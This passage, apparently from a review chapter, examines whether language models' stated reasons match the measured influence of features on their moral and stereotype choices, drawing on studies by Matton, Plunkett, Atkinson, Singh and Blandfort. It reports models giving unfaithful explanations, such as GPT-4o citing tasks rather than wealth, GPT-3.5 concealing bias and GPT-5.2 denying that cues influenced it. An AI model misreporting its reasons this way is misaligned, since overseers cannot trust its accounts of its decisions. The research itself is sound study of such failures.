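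The sum runs over the possible answers y, and the result is zero if the edit changes nothing. The measure grows faster than the change in probability. If a model first chooses each of two answers half the time, raising one answer to 75% gives an effect of 0.13, and raising it to 100% gives 0.69. The same answers could therefore produce a different correlation if the researcher measured effects in percentage points.

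The explanation score is the share of explanations, across all versions of the question, that imply the feature influenced the answer. GPT-4o also judged whether each explanation implied this.

To save money, Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions from each set and limited the number of answers to each version. Effects estimated separately from so few answers would be noisy, so they used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together so that each one borrows information from the others. It assumes that features of the same kind, such as social identity, have effects of similar size throughout the set, although the direction may differ between questions. A single question often has too few features for a reliable correlation, so a second hierarchical model estimates the correlations for each question and for the whole set together. These are the correlations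 for the whole sets, with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain, but the patterns behind the scores are clearer. On the stereotype questions, both GPT models nearly always cited what the two people were doing, whether or not it had affected the answer, and almost never cited the people's social identity.

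One question in Matton and colleagues' study describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question mentioned the men's wealth, GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When their wealth was left out, it often picked the man who was asking for help. They suggest that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity.

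GPT-3.5 more often concealed a bias in whom it picked. It had the highest score, but its failures may be the more harmful kind.

Scores for single questions need careful interpretation because the hierarchical model pulls them toward the average for the set. For GPT-4o on the bake sale question, the plain correlation over the three features is −0.50, but the published score is −0.34. For Claude, all three features had an effect of 0.03, so there is almost no variation to correlate. Claude's published score of 0.45 presumably comes mostly from the other questions.

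GPT-4o also made mistakes in its edits. In one question, it had to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman but swapped their genders too, so the measured effect of race in that question includes the effect of gender.

### Weights that researchers put there

All these comparisons depend on estimating the true weights correctly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead trained known weights into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 on five features, such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices by each decision-maker but not the weights. The weights estimated from the models' new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

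In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature. Asking for numbers solves the problem of scale, and allowing negative numbers shows whether the model gets the direction of each weight right. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For versions of the models without the training on choices, the correlations with the same weights were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not guessing from common sense.

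Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for new decision-makers, for whom the models had learned no weights and used their own assumptions, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation the researchers know of in people is about 0.80.

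A model can give an accurate report without observing its own decision process. Training may have separately taught it to choose small condos for Macbeth and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models introspect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for strict introspection. The report must depend on internal states that the input does not reveal, and it must come from a representation about those states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passes a threshold would report correctly without meeting the second condition. Singh and colleagues say that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guessing from the input, but that the reports in that study may still come from stored self-knowledge.

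Singh and colleagues retested other claims of introspection. One was based on models that had learned to predict labels researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels equally well, so the models had not needed access to their internal states.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence inside the network. They distinguish an accurate report from a grounded one, which comes from the same process as the choices. They repeated the training on invented decision-makers with Qwen3 32B, an open model, and tested it during training. After 1,000 training steps, its choices already followed the intended weights (0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to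 report anything. Removing the trained parts layer by layer showed that the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For every model, they measured how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of contributions had a similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, all the accurate reporters started from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so something else that changed between the stages could also explain the difference.

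The result also fits the stored-knowledge view, since a single stored fact could influence both the choice and the report. Checking explanations in practice requires knowing whether a report would change if the weight did. It may not change right away, since after 1,000 steps training had already changed the model's choices, but its descriptions did not yet match them.

### Cues that a model says did not matter

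Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of feature, a cue that pushes the model toward one side, in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. Models chose which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old ones. Each choice appeared without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. The seven kinds of cue included "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group, a claimed survey result and three worked examples.

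The cues shifted the choice rates of five models by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when the researchers repeated the choices without a cue. Of the significant shifts, 17.7% went in the opposite direction from the one the cue was meant to produce.

The researchers then asked two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had affected their choice. In 78% of the trials from conditions where a cue had backfired, the model named the cue and denied that it had mattered.

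This figure mostly reflects one model, since 5,100 of the 5,200 trials come from GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. It also pools the choices about whom to save with a set of stereotype questions. DeepSeek admitted the influence in 92% of its 100 trials.

Many of the denials may be true, although Blandfort and colleagues call the pattern an inconsistency between what the models say and what their choices reveal. They identified backfires from choice rates over a whole condition, not from single trials. GPT-5.2 saved the young in 57% of choices without a cue and in 70% when the user expressed a preference for saving the old. A change in 13 of every 100 verdicts is enough to produce that rise, and in the other 87 the model could truthfully say that the remark had made no difference. GPT-5.2 denied an influence in 83% of its backfire trials on these choices, so if this cue is typical, every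 denial could be correct.

The true share could also be much lower, because a cue may change verdicts in both directions and the changes partly cancel. Checking would require repeating each choice without the cue. In one trial, GPT-5.2 said it had saved seven people over six because of the numbers, whatever their ages. If it also saves the seven without the cue, its denial that the cue influenced it is correct. The check is feasible because GPT-5.2's usual answer changed in only 1.4% of comparisons when the researchers reran the choices without a cue.

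### When a mismatch does not make the explanation false

The same problem arises whenever a researcher compares an average weight with the explanation of one verdict. The tie-breaking judge described earlier saves the larger group and considers age only when the groups are equal. With groups of one to five people, its AMCE for youth is 0.10. If it says it saved two girls over two elderly women because they were younger, that reason is true, even though the small average weight makes it look doubtful. Conversely, a large average weight for the number of lives would not make PaLM 2's reason true in a dilemma with equal groups.

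The remedy is to change the cited feature in that dilemma and ask the model again. Toker and colleagues distinguish a feature's effect in one text from its average effect over many texts, and use the effect in the one text to judge explanations of single cases. Matton and colleagues do the same.

Even within one dilemma, interactions complicate the check. Judge 1, introduced earlier, approves 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the harm is a means and the agent also uses personal force. In a story with both features, removing either one brings approval back to 80%. "Because he used the man's body" and "because he shoved him" are therefore both correct but incomplete explanations. A researcher who had tested harm as a means only in stories without force would have called the first explanation false.

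The opposite problem occurs when either of two features would be enough to produce the verdict. Suppose a model condemns any act that involves a lie or an injury, and a story contains both. Removing just one of them doesn't change the verdict, so the model's true explanation, that the agent lied and hurt someone, appears entirely false. Only removing both reveals their influence. Matton and colleagues changed one feature at a time and suggest changing several together in future work, so that their method can handle features that go together.

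A feature can also act through another one. Suppose a model saves a woman instead of a man and explains that she probably has children to look after. The dilemma does not mention children, and the researcher varied only gender, so the weight falls on gender, which the model never cites. But the model may have inferred children from gender and acted on that inference, in which case its explanation is accurate about the last step. If the weight of gender disappears once the text says that neither person has children, the explanation was right about that step, though it left out the stereotype behind the inference.

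Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that in people too, the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects influence moral verdicts through judgments that are not themselves moral. If one of these is a judgment about what the agent intended, as the ratings in Fränken and colleagues' study suggest, then someone who explains a verdict by saying "he meant the man to be hit" has named a real step between the causal structure of the story and the verdict.

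Leaving a feature out of an explanation is also different from denying that it mattered. Matton and colleagues treat an omitted feature as one the model implies had no influence. That is reasonable when the feature decided the answer, as gender did in the nursing example, but less so when it only contributed, because people and models rarely list every contributing factor. A researcher can get an explicit claim, which can be true or false, by asking the model whether its verdict would have been the same if the woman had been a man, and can then check the claim by running that version.

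### What a match leaves open

Cushman and colleagues warn that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. Participants who correctly named the difference between an act and an omission had both stories in front of them, and may have worked out the reason only when asked.

A model's stated reasons may also match its weights because of general knowledge. Before any training on invented decision-makers, all but the smallest of Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen3 models already reported their weights better than chance. The researchers attribute this to common sense, which shapes both the choices and the reports. General knowledge could help even more with most moral dilemmas, because almost anyone would guess that a judge who saves five people over one cares about the number of lives. A useful control is to have another model or a person guess the weights from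 the dilemmas alone. If those guesses match the weights as well as the model's own explanations do, the explanations are no evidence that the model has special knowledge of its reasons.

A correlation can be high even if the explanations are wrong about direction, because neither the effects nor the citation rates have a sign in Matton and colleagues' method. A model would get full credit for citing wealth even if it said it favoured the poorer man and swapping the men's wealth showed that it favoured the richer one. The correlation also doesn't depend on how often the model cites its reasons overall. If the model in the example above cited every feature half as often, the correlation would still be 0.42.

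A match between the weights and the stated reasons covers only the features that the researcher varied. A model could cite lives, age and legal crossing in exact proportion to their weights and still choose the first option in a third of all dilemmas, regardless of its content. If the researcher added the option's position as a feature, position would have a large weight, and probably no explanation would cite it.
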